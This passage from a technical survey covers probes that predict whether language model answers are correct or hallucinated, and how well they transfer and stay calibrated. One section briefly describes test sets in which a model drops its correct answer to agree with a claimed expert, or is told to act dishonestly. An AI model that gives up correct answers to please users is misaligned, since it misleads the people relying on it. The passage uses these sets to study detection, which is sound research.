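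The results below are for Qwen3-8B. SimpleQA contains factual questions that language models rarely answer correctly. The last row is an estimate of the error from giving every question in a dataset the same score, equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset. The estimate is based on the paper's random baseline and the model's accuracies.

| Trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | MMLU |
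|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.241 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.126 |
| SimpleQA | 0.426 | 0.031 | 0.437 | 0.223 | 0.450 | 0.396 |
| GSM8K | 0.216 | 0.518 | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.157 | 0.112 |
| MATH | 0.324 | 0.857 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.136 |
| AIME | 0.221 | 0.438 | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.058 | 0.153 |
| MMLU | 0.264 | 0.622 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.297 | 0.099 |
| *Model accuracy* | 60% | 3% | 94% | 83% | 21% | 79% |
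| *Constant score* | 0.19 | at most 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The MATH probe does well on AIME, with an error of 0.077. If its mean score had stayed at 0.83, the model's accuracy on MATH, the error would have been at least 0.38, so its scores must have fallen by roughly as much as the model's accuracy. The TriviaQA probe's scores also fell on SimpleQA. Their mean there is at most 0.27, compared with about 0.60 on TriviaQA, although this is still well above the model's accuracy of 3%.

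Errors can be very large outside the training domain. The MATH probe has an error of 0.857 on SimpleQA, so its mean score must be above 0.8 for questions that the model almost never gets right. Maths problems may be hard because they need many steps, and a probe that has learned to detect such problems could give a high score to a short factual question that is hard because it concerns an obscure person.

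Probes don't always transfer well within maths either. For gpt-oss-20b, the MATH probe's error on AIME is 0.253, compared with 0.097 for a probe trained on AIME. A constant score would do better than the MATH probe. But this model's TriviaQA probe predicts success on GSM8K slightly better than the GSM8K probe does (an error of 0.027 versus 0.029). The direction and size of the transfer error therefore depend on the language model as well as on the two datasets.

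Training a probe on several domains at once helps mainly on those domains. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K has an error of 0.108 on TriviaQA and 0.041 on GSM8K, about as good as separate probes. In all three models, adding TriviaQA to the GSM8K training data reduced the error on AIME but increased it on MATH, although the paper claims that training on both improves transfer to related datasets such as MATH.

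Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *No Answer Needed*. Their question-only linear probes, trained on trivia, also predicted success on other knowledge datasets but generalized poorly to questions that needed mathematical reasoning.

### General and domain-specific truth directions

One explanation for these failures is that a language model encodes truth along many directions, some of which work in most domains and others in only one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Logistic regression probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others.

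Probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.55, close to chance, on two datasets about lying. In one, the model gave up its original answer to an exam question and adopted the answer of a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as breaking the user's expectations. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. So there is a direction that works for all these domains, but training on a single domain doesn't reliably find it.

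Ying and colleagues could explain almost all of the variation in transfer from a measure of how similar two probes are. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' logits on the test data. It explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine between the weight vectors explained 56%. The activations have 8,192 entries but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions, and the cosine also counts differences along directions that hardly affect any score.

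The measure is less useful for predicting transfer in practice, because w_B comes from a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain. It also can't predict calibration, because it doesn't depend on the length of the weights or on the bias.

Ying and colleagues looked for directions that work in only one domain by removing four general directions from the activations and then training new probes on single domains. These probes still classified statements from their training domain accurately, but their accuracy on other domains fell towards chance. An ordinary probe can mix general and domain-specific directions, since both help it fit the training labels.

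Such a mixture would make a transferred probe overconfident. Suppose a general direction and a domain-specific direction each contribute 1 to a statement's logit, for a total of 2 and a score of 0.88. In a new domain where the specific direction is unrelated to truth, only the general contribution is evidence, and the score should be 0.73. The specific direction's contribution still varies between statements, so it pushes scores away from 0.5 without making them more accurate. Ying and colleagues' main transfer results use AUROC, so we can't use them to estimate the size of this effect in practice.

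### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

A probe can also transfer well while tracking a signal other than correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, considers one such signal, the model's own judgement of its answer. Most answers that a model endorses are right and most that it rejects are wrong, so a probe trained on correctness labels may learn to detect endorsement instead.

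Lu separated the two by sampling eight answers to each question from a model and keeping one right and one wrong answer. Lu then prompted the same model to judge whether each answer was correct, and kept only pairs for which both judgements were confident. The probes read activations at the final token of the answer, which came before the request for a judgement.

To tell whether a probe tracks correctness or the model's own judgement, Lu compared right answers that the model rejects with wrong answers that it endorses. A correctness probe should score the right answers higher, and a self-judgement probe should score the wrong ones higher. Lu first fitted an ordinary difference-of-means direction on maths problems and tested it on questions about film actors, and also did the reverse. Both times, the direction ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in all four models.

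Lu then estimated a direction for each property. The self-judgement direction is the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers, calculated separately for right and wrong answers. The correctness direction is the average difference between right and wrong answers, calculated separately for endorsed and rejected ones. The table shows each direction's AUROC for its own label, averaged over middle and later layers, on the conflicting cases in the other domain.

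| Model | Maths to films: self-judgement | Maths to films: correctness | Films to maths: self-judgement | Films to maths: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction transfers in every case, while the correctness direction always scores below 0.5. The same pattern appeared when Lu applied the directions to MMLU and TruthfulQA. It remained after Lu controlled for the answer's length and the probability the model assigned to it.

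The low values for correctness exaggerate the probes' weakness. Every right answer in this test is one that the model rejected, so any direction that still partly encodes the model's own judgement will rank correctness in reverse. Lu selected these conflicts deliberately, so the test doesn't estimate how common they are among ordinary answers. Detecting hard questions, which probably helped the maths probes on AIME, doesn't raise a probe's score here because each question in the sample contributed one right and one wrong answer.

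Lu doesn't measure calibration, but a probe that tracks the model's judgement of its own answers would stay calibrated only in domains where that judgement is as accurate as in the original domain. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to answers the model endorses and 0.2 to answers it rejects, and these scores match how often such answers are correct in the original domain. In a new domain where only 60% of endorsed answers are correct, the 0.9 should be 0.6. If the model endorses answers as often as before, the distribution of scores doesn't change, so detecting the miscalibration would require labels.

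### Moving a probe to another model

A probe trained on one language model generally doesn't work on another. The models' activations often differ in size. For example, they have 4,096 entries in Qwen3-8B and 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. Even when the sizes match, entry 700 need not represent the same thing in two separately trained models.

In an extreme case, a second model could have the same activations as the first but with the entries in a different order. Its activations would contain the same information about truth, but a probe copied from the first model would multiply almost every weight by the wrong entry. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the copied weights would be almost unrelated to the right ones.

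We could run the same texts through both models and fit a linear map M that predicts the old model's activations from the new model's. The score for a new activation h′ would then be σ(w·Mh′ + b). Fitting M needs no truth labels, but errors in M would change the direction and scale of the logits, so we would still need to recalibrate the probe.

A correctness probe's labels also change from one model to another. On AIME, Qwen3-8B answers 21% of the questions correctly, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct 47% and gpt-oss-20b 69%. Even if Qwen3-8B's probe were translated perfectly to gpt-oss-20b, it would still predict when Qwen3-8B succeeds, not when gpt-oss-20b does. A truth probe doesn't have this problem, because the facts are the same for both models.

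A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so its activations probably keep much of their meaning, and a probe trained on the original model may still rank statements well. The probe's calibration is easier to disrupt than its ranking. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation, every logit of a linear probe with weight vector w changes by w·δ. The AUROC stays the same, but when w·δ is 1, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.73. If fine-tuning stretches the activations along w, the scores become more extreme.

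Fine-tuning can also rearrange the truth directions. Ying and colleagues fitted separate probes to Llama models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. Before this training, probes trained on factual statements detected answers changed to please a user with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.59 and 0.62, respectively. A team that checked transfer only on the original model would overestimate how well probes work on the version people use.

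Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long reasoning can make correctness easier for probes to detect. On MATH, probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B classified answers better and had lower calibration error than probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model. Zhang and colleagues, like Ying and colleagues, trained a new probe for each model, so neither study measured how well calibrated an old probe would be after a model update.

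A probe can perform worse even on the same model if the model runs at a different numerical precision. During development, Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained probes at one precision and used them at another, and AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

### Observer models that read other models' text

Keeping the probe on one fixed model that reads other models' responses avoids this problem. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes for unsupported claims run on what they call an observer model, which reads the passages, the question and the finished response but writes nothing. Changing the model that wrote the response changes only the text the observer reads, so the probe also works for closed models whose activations outsiders can't see.

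Each probe was trained and tested on responses from six language models. Leaving one model's responses out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. Probes on the smallest observer model, with 3 billion parameters, did almost as well as those on the largest, with 14 billion.

Calibration suffered more than ranking because the six models make mistakes at very different rates. GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9.3% of its responses, while some weaker models did so in more than half. When Rathmayr and colleagues evaluated question answering, summarization and descriptions of data separately, the ECE reached 0.121, compared with at most 0.088 over all responses. They don't report an ECE for each writing model. If the models differed only in how often they make unsupported claims, a score of 0.50 that is calibrated at the overall rate of 34.9% should fall to 0.17 for a model that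 makes them in 10% of its responses.

A threshold of 0.5 also works poorly for models that make few errors. F1 fell to about 0.40 on the two models with error rates near 10%, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 over all six. Some of this drop would occur even with perfect calibration, because F1 tends to be lower when errors are rare.

Checking a response against supplied passages is a relatively easy task for an observer model because its input contains all the information it needs. Without the passages, judging whether an answer is true would depend on what the observer learned in training. If a 3-billion-parameter observer had never learned a fact that a larger model states correctly, the observer's activations might not distinguish the true statement from a plausible false one.

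## From short answers to claims in long texts

The observer probes of Rathmayr and colleagues give each response a single score. A biography or legal summary can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, and a single score doesn't show which ones to check. Scoring claims separately is harder, partly because researchers often train probes on short answers that make only one claim. The detectors below also reverse the direction of the score, so a high value means that a token or claim is probably unsupported, or what their builders call a hallucination.

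### The unit of scoring sets the base rate

*D-Score* (2026) defines a claim as a checkable assertion and calls it atomic when an evaluator treats it as a single unit. A probe can score each atomic claim, each token or the whole text, and the base rate differs between these three levels.

In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote several long answers to each of about 21,000 fact-seeking prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the entities, meaning checkable details such as names, dates, numbers and citations. The average answer had 65 entities. Gemini, with web search, labelled 65.5% of all entities as supported, 22.9% as not supported and 11.6% as having insufficient information.

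The next table applies these averages to an invented text of 1,300 tokens, with five tokens per entity.

| Unit | Number in the text | Number unsupported | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1,300 | 75 | 6% |
| Entity | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Whole text | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A whole text counts as unsupported if any part of it is, under the rule Rathmayr and colleagues use for their shorter responses. If each entity had an independent 23% chance of being unsupported, a text with 65 entities would have no unsupported ones about once in 20 million times. A calibrated score for whether such a text is unsupported would therefore almost always be close to 1.

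The base rate of hallucinations also depends on how the tester treats the 11.6% with insufficient information. Counting them as acceptable gives 23%, leaving them out gives 26%, and counting them as hallucinated gives 35%.

### Neighbouring claims depend on each other

Later text can depend strongly on earlier text. If a biography gives the wrong birth year, the age at graduation is likely to be wrong too. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma to correct or retract its own doubtful claims, which reduced hallucinations by 58%. Leaving the corrections in the text while the model wrote the rest accounted for 35 of those 58 percentage points.

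Correlated labels within a text make a test set less informative than the same number of independent labels. Suppose a tester labels all 65 entities in each of 50 texts, and the labels within a text have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the estimated base rate is then 1 + 64 × 0.1 = 7.4 times as large as for independent entities. The 3,250 labels give as much information about the base rate as 439 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points.

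Earlier text can also affect the probe directly. In the premise experiments of Schouten and colleagues, unrelated text changed one probe's scores almost as much as relevant text did. Most claims in a long answer follow hundreds of words about something else, so the same effect could change their scores.

### Entity probes trained on long texts

The main study of probes on long texts is *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Its probes score entities because an entity has clear boundaries in the text, so a probe can flag it while the model is still writing. Methods that rewrite a text as a list of separate claims lose the link between each claim and its tokens in the original text.

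Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and built a set ten times larger, LongFact++, with questions on specialist topics, famous people, research citations and landmark court cases. Language models answered the prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet with web search extracted the entities and checked whether each one was real and correct in its context. They counted entities labeled "not supported" or "insufficient information" as hallucinated, and discarded any they could not match to the original text.

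The linear probe computes the usual score σ(w·h + b) at every token, from a layer 95% of the way through the model. A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains adapters in the layers below. Both versions minimise

(1 − ω) · Σ wᵢ · loss(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ loss(yₛ, max pᵢ)

where "loss" is the log loss. The first sum runs over tokens. Each token in an entity has the entity's label and a weight of 10, while tokens outside entities have the label 0 and a weight of 1. The second sum runs over entities and uses only the highest token score in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later from the most suspicious token in each entity. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong.

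The two main models were the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Their probes were trained on about 25,000 texts, a mixture of long answers and short answers to TriviaQA questions. The table gives the AUROC for four test sets. HealthBench (long medical answers) and MATH were not in the training data.

| Test set | Linear, 8B | LoRA, 8B | Linear, 70B | LoRA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
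| LongFact | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On LongFact, the LoRA probes found only about 70% of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. They also trained probes for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B on 2,000 long answers from each model. The LoRA probes again ranked entities better than the linear ones.

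LoRA adapters can also change the text the probe scores. Unregularized adapters lowered the MMLU accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalizing departures from the original model's output probabilities brought accuracy back to 71.2%, while the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. A model whose answers change will probably hallucinate at a different rate, so calibration measured on the original model's text may not hold for the adapted model.

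### Transfer between short and long answers

Long answers take a lot of work to label, so it would help if probes could be trained on short ones alone. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, training some only on long answers from LongFact and others only on short answers from TriviaQA. They used training sets of several sizes, with three random seeds for each.

The probes trained on long texts came within 0.05 AUROC of the probes trained on short answers when both were tested on short answers. When both were tested on long texts, the probes trained on short answers remained about 0.10 AUROC behind. Training on more short answers improved them but did not close the gap.

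The way Obeso and colleagues chose the short answers may explain part of this difference. They sampled five answers to each TriviaQA question, kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, and balanced the two groups. This removes the questions on which the model is unsure. A probe trained on the remaining ones has no examples of when to give a score of 0.5, and its test on short answers is easier than ordinary use.

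The simple model used earlier for the medical styles gives a rough estimate of the effect on calibration. Suppose a probe is calibrated on balanced short answers with an AUROC of 0.92, and its AUROC on long texts is 0.75. If half the entities in the long texts are hallucinated, then 66% of those scored 0.80 should be hallucinated. If only 35% of the entities are hallucinated, that figure should drop to 51%.

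### Calibration of the entity probes

Obeso and colleagues report AUROC and recall but no ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram. We can still calculate a minimum calibration error from one of their experiments. They used LoRA probes to monitor the models on SimpleQA and stopped any answer in which a token scored above 0.5, so the highest score in each remaining answer was 0.5 or less. If these highest scores were calibrated, at most half of the remaining answers would be wrong.

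| Model | Questions answered without the probe | Questions answered with it | Wrong among those | Smallest possible ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% | 19.1% | 49.6% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 2.2% | 51.2% | 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% | 7.6% | 62.4% | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% | 9.2% | 76.8% | 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% | 11.2% | 88.7% | 0.39 |

The last column is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, minus 0.5. The true calibration errors are probably larger, since the average score of these answers must have been below 0.5. Even for Llama-3.3-70B, the scores would be calibrated only if almost every accepted answer scored just under the threshold.

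A change in base rate could produce errors of this size. Without the probe, 94.5% of Qwen's answers were wrong. If 35% of the entities in the probe's training data were hallucinated, as in the Gemma texts, a score of 0.20 should rise to 0.89 on SimpleQA. The three models with the largest errors are also the ones whose probes were probably trained without short answers. These probes' scores were far too low on short answers, although in the transfer test on Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on long texts ranked short answers almost as well as probes trained on short answers.

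Prasad and colleagues use one probe to find entities and another to estimate the probability that each is hallucinated. The second probe is a small attention network that reads activations across the whole entity. It has an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data, and they describe it as well calibrated, with scores that correspond closely to observed frequencies.

That check used entities marked by Gemini. In use, the first probe has to find the entities, and the activations come from the model after further training. With corrections left in the text, 85% of the entities scored at 0.7 or more were hallucinated. That is consistent with calibration, because the average score of these entities must be between 0.7 and 1. But the system flagged only 56% of all hallucinated entities. The others scored below 0.7 or were never marked as entities. An ECE computed over scored entities leaves out any that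 the first probe missed.

### From token scores to a claim score

Scoring a claim usually means combining the scores of several tokens. The invented example below compares three common rules for doing this on two five-token entities.

| Entity | Token scores | Mean | Last token | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False date, with the error in the last token | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
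| True name, with one false alarm | 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The *maximum* detects an error wherever it occurs, but a false alarm on any one token is enough to flag a true claim. Suppose each token of a true claim has an independent 5% chance of scoring above the threshold. A ten-token claim then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of being wrongly flagged.

| Tokens in a true claim | 1 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 50 |
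|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 23% | 40% | 49% | 92% |

Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real rate for a ten-token claim will be between 5% and 40%. If the tokens were independent, the rate per token would have to be 0.5% to keep the claim's rate at 5%. The right threshold therefore depends on the length of the claim, and Platt scaling with a single slope and intercept for all lengths can't correct for this.

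A false alarm rate of 5% per token is realistic. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models to mark errors in mathematical reasoning. Their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged an average of 5.2% of the tokens in error-free solutions to MATH problems. The largest, with 8 billion, flagged 1.3%. A solution can have hundreds of tokens, so even the lower rate could produce a false alarm in most error-free solutions if the alarms didn't cluster.

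The training loss may contribute to these false alarms. Min and colleagues give hallucinated tokens extra weight because they are rare, and this makes the scores too high, as any such class weighting does. They calculate the weights separately for each response, so no single change to the bias would undo the effect.

Training on the maximum reduces the problem. In the final stage of Obeso and colleagues' training, the log loss applies to the highest score in each entity, which pushes that score towards a probability. This should work for entities about as long as those in the training data, where the median is 5 tokens and 90% have at most 13. For MATH, however, Obeso and colleagues take the maximum over the entire solution, which is much longer. By the end of training, the loss also ignores tokens outside entities, so nothing keeps their scores low.

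The *mean* has the opposite weakness, because one wrong token has little effect on the score of a long claim. It also doesn't depend on how much independent evidence the tokens provide. If two tokens both score 0.8, their mean is 0.8, which is the right score for the claim if both tokens reflect the same evidence. But if their evidence is independent and the base rate is 50%, the two odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, and the claim should score 0.94.

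Rathmayr and colleagues average the activations before applying the probe. For a linear probe, this equals averaging the token logits. They train the probe on averaged activations, so its weights and bias fit the scale of the averages. They also combine this probe with the maximum score from a separate token-level detector. Raising the weight of the maximum from 0.45 to 0.50 changed AUROC by only 0.0004, but F1 at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.820 to 0.804.

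Probing the *last token* gives one score per claim regardless of length, and the model has processed the entire claim by then. However, the signal of an error may be strongest at an earlier token.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, compromise between these rules by using a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count more. Their small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.953 on LongFact texts, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. Both figures are uncertain because their table gives the same values for accuracy as for AUROC, which is almost certainly an error.

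*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the mean and maximum uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions and compares the result with a reference distribution. The method's guarantees allow for texts of random length. Comparing probe scores with a reference distribution could also make them comparable across lengths, but a score's position in that distribution is not a probability of error, because an unusually high score could still belong to a true claim if false claims are rare.

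### The first hallucinated token

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) tested whether errors are equally detectable throughout a hallucinated passage. They used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people marked text that the source passages don't support. They measured the uncertainty of each model's predictions at each token for three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B.

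The AUROC for distinguishing hallucinated tokens from ordinary ones was nearly 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. This is probably because the rest of a wrong name is predictable once the model has written the start, so the model is no longer uncertain. The pattern was the same for first and later hallucinated passages, but the first-token AUROC varied widely between responses.

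If a probe behaved the same way, the rule for combining token scores would matter a lot. The median hallucinated passage had six to eight tokens. Suppose the first of seven tokens has an AUROC of 0.80, the other six have 0.52, and all are independent. Averaging their scores would give an AUROC of about 0.67, worse than using the first token alone. Using only the last token would give 0.52, barely better than chance. First and later tokens would also need separate calibration, because the same score would be stronger evidence in one position than in the other.

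Snel and Oh expect hidden states to strengthen the effect, but they did not test probes, and the opposite is also possible. An activation can carry information from earlier tokens, so a probe might still detect that a name is wrong after the model's predictions have become confident.

Neighbouring tokens usually have the same label, and some detectors, such as *CORTEX* (2026), use this to adjust their token scores. Such adjustments can produce overconfidence if they treat neighbouring scores as independent evidence. For example, five tokens might each score 0.7 because of the same signal. Multiplying their odds would raise the score to 0.99 without any new information.

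### Labels without an answer key

TriviaQA comes with reference answers, so the main difficulty is deciding which wordings match them. For long texts, Obeso and colleagues get their labels from a model that searches the web. In one of two checks, a human annotator agreed with the model's labels on 84% of 50 entities. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%.

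They also inserted 904 factual errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The annotation model found 729 of them, or 80.6%. It missed the other 175 because it never extracted the text containing them; it correctly labelled every inserted error it did extract. The missed errors count as ordinary background text in training and don't appear in an entity-level test. Of the true entities it extracted, the model labelled 15.8% as hallucinated.

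This second kind of mistake directly affects calibration. If the annotator mislabels true entities at random, an entity that is false with probability p will be labelled hallucinated with probability p + 0.158(1 − p). A probe perfectly calibrated to these labels would give 0.16 to an entity that is certainly true, and 0.50 to one with a 41% chance of being false. If 35% of entities are labelled hallucinated, only about 22% are really false, and the probe's ECE would be at least 0.12 against the facts but zero against the annotator's labels.

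AUROC is much less sensitive to the choice of annotator. When Obeso and colleagues relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, the AUROC of the Llama-3.1-8B probe rose from 0.910 to 0.923. That comparison doesn't show whether the two annotators labelled the same share of entities as hallucinated.

Repeated labelling reduces random errors but can't remove errors that the annotators share. Prasad and colleagues checked each entity twice and changed the label to "insufficient information" when the two checks disagreed. That category therefore mixes claims that lack evidence with claims on which Gemini gave inconsistent answers. Min and colleagues average the judgements of four models, so a target of 0.25 can mean that one of the four marked the claim as wrong. This target measures agreement between the models, and it equals the probability of an error only if a quarter of such claims are in fact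 wrong.

Focusing on entities also misses some kinds of error. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" contains a real organisation and a real year, but the election may never have happened. In such cases, the annotation model sometimes marks the whole phrase. These longer spans make the maximum score more likely to be too high.

### What a calibration test on long texts would need

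*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, a 2026 benchmark of scientific question answering, describes calibration in long-form generation as poorly characterized at scale. A useful test for probes would keep the unit and the rule for combining tokens the same in training and testing. It would compare scores with observed frequencies separately for short and long claims, and for claims near the beginning and end of a text, because errors in different groups can cancel out in an overall ECE.

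People would have to check a random sample of the labels, including some passages from which the annotator extracted nothing. With 200 hand-checked true entities, the tester could estimate a false positive rate of 16% with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, then use that estimate to correct the observed frequencies. Comparing results with and without the "insufficient information" entities would show how much the results depend on that category. Setting a conformal threshold for removing doubtful claims would require labels of the same quality.

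To allow for dependence between claims in the same text, the tester should keep all claims from one text on the same side of the split between calibration and test data, and resample whole texts when computing error bars. Labelling a few claims in each of many texts also takes fewer labels for the same precision than labelling every claim in a few texts. With a correlation of 0.1 within texts and a base rate of 23%, estimating the base rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 13,000 labels if the tester labels all 65 entities in each of 201 texts. It takes about 3,400 if the tester labels ten random entities in each of 336 texts.

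## Probes compared with token probabilities and stated confidence under shift

Training a probe requires labelled answers and access to a model's activations, while token probabilities and stated confidence require neither. A probe is therefore worth training only if it outperforms these measures on the same answers and still does so when the questions differ from its training questions. Most comparisons use thousands of labels for the probe and none for the other measures, so part of the probe's advantage may come from the labels rather than the activations.

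### Early results on GPT-2 and GPT-J

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with output probabilities for two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They queried each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to two possible answers, and trained a linear probe on the final layer to classify question-answer pairs as right or wrong. They used yes/no questions from BoolQ, true and false claims written by crowdworkers from CREAK, and science questions from SciQ, each paired with one right and one wrong answer.

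| Dataset | Model | Query accuracy | Probe accuracy | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues found that in most disagreements between the probe and the query, at least one of the two was uncertain. They looked for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the query confidently wrong, because some researchers had taken the probes' higher accuracy as a sign that language models "know" the right answer but output another. These cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes.

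Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on those uncertain items. Suppose the probe assigns 0.55 to answer A, the query assigns 0.95 to answer B, and A is right in 55% of such cases and B in the rest. The probe is then only ten percentage points more accurate than the query, but its Brier score is 0.25 and the query's is 0.50. Liu and colleagues' reliability plot for GPT-J is consistent with this, since the probes were well calibrated on all three datasets and the queries were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

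They also point out that the probe was trained on many examples, while querying the model used none. After they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question-answer pairs, querying it outperformed the original model's probe by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, but did worse by 1.7% on BoolQ.

With raw queries, two different models may each have given nearly the same verdict to every question, which would explain why both scored exactly 61.8% on BoolQ and about 50% on CREAK. A few labels would be enough to correct a constant lean towards "true". Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template per experiment and expect that better ones exist, especially for CREAK.

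### Forecasting questions

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares probes with stated confidence on questions about news events, such as where a court hearing will take place. Its main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast. The prompt describes a reward based on the Brier score of the model's stated probability, so stated confidence is probably a stronger baseline here than in most studies.

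| Model | Source of test questions | Probe ECE | Stated confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Same as training | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Same as training | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Same as training | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe has the lower ECE in every row, but it isn't more robust to the new sources than the stated confidence is. From the home questions to the Al Jazeera questions, ECE rises by 0.096 for the probe and 0.085 for the stated confidence. On the sports questions, ECE rises by 0.020 for the probe and falls slightly for the stated confidence. An ECE of 0.140 is also poor for anyone who wants to use the probe's scores as probabilities.

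The type of probe also affects calibration. The deployed probe is a covariance probe, which averages products of learned projections over all the tokens up to the end of the reasoning and then applies a linear layer. Attention probes, which average the activations with learned weights, ranked answers about as well but were persistently overconfident. The choice of the covariance probe seems to be based partly on results on the home test questions, which would make the 0.044 slightly optimistic.

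In distribution, the probe and stated confidence rank the forecaster's answers equally well, so the probe's only advantage is that its values are closer to the actual accuracy. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those with 0.75 only 44%. Lowering 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 would remove much of the error, and the probe's training labels would be more than enough to fit such a mapping. The study doesn't test this on forecasting questions.

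Recalibration could help less with the two GLM models, because their probes also rank answers better than stated confidence does (AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.783, against 0.669 and 0.691). For GLM-4.7-Flash, the reasoning often contained a draft of the answer. On the 423 answers that had no draft and a usable stated confidence, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than that of stated confidence, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111.

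### Factual questions and a test on maths

Xi and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence, which the forecasting comparison did not do. Their TriviaQA-trained probe beat the raw stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and Brier score in all 24 comparisons, across two models and four datasets. They then fitted isotonic regression and Platt scaling to the stated confidence on TriviaQA and applied both maps unchanged to the other datasets. They also used a baseline that applies logistic regression to surface features: response length, stated confidence, number of hesitations and token probability.

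| ECE for Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | EntityQuestions | NQ-open | SimpleQA-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.074 | 0.089 |
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.178 | 0.529 | 0.436 | 0.661 |
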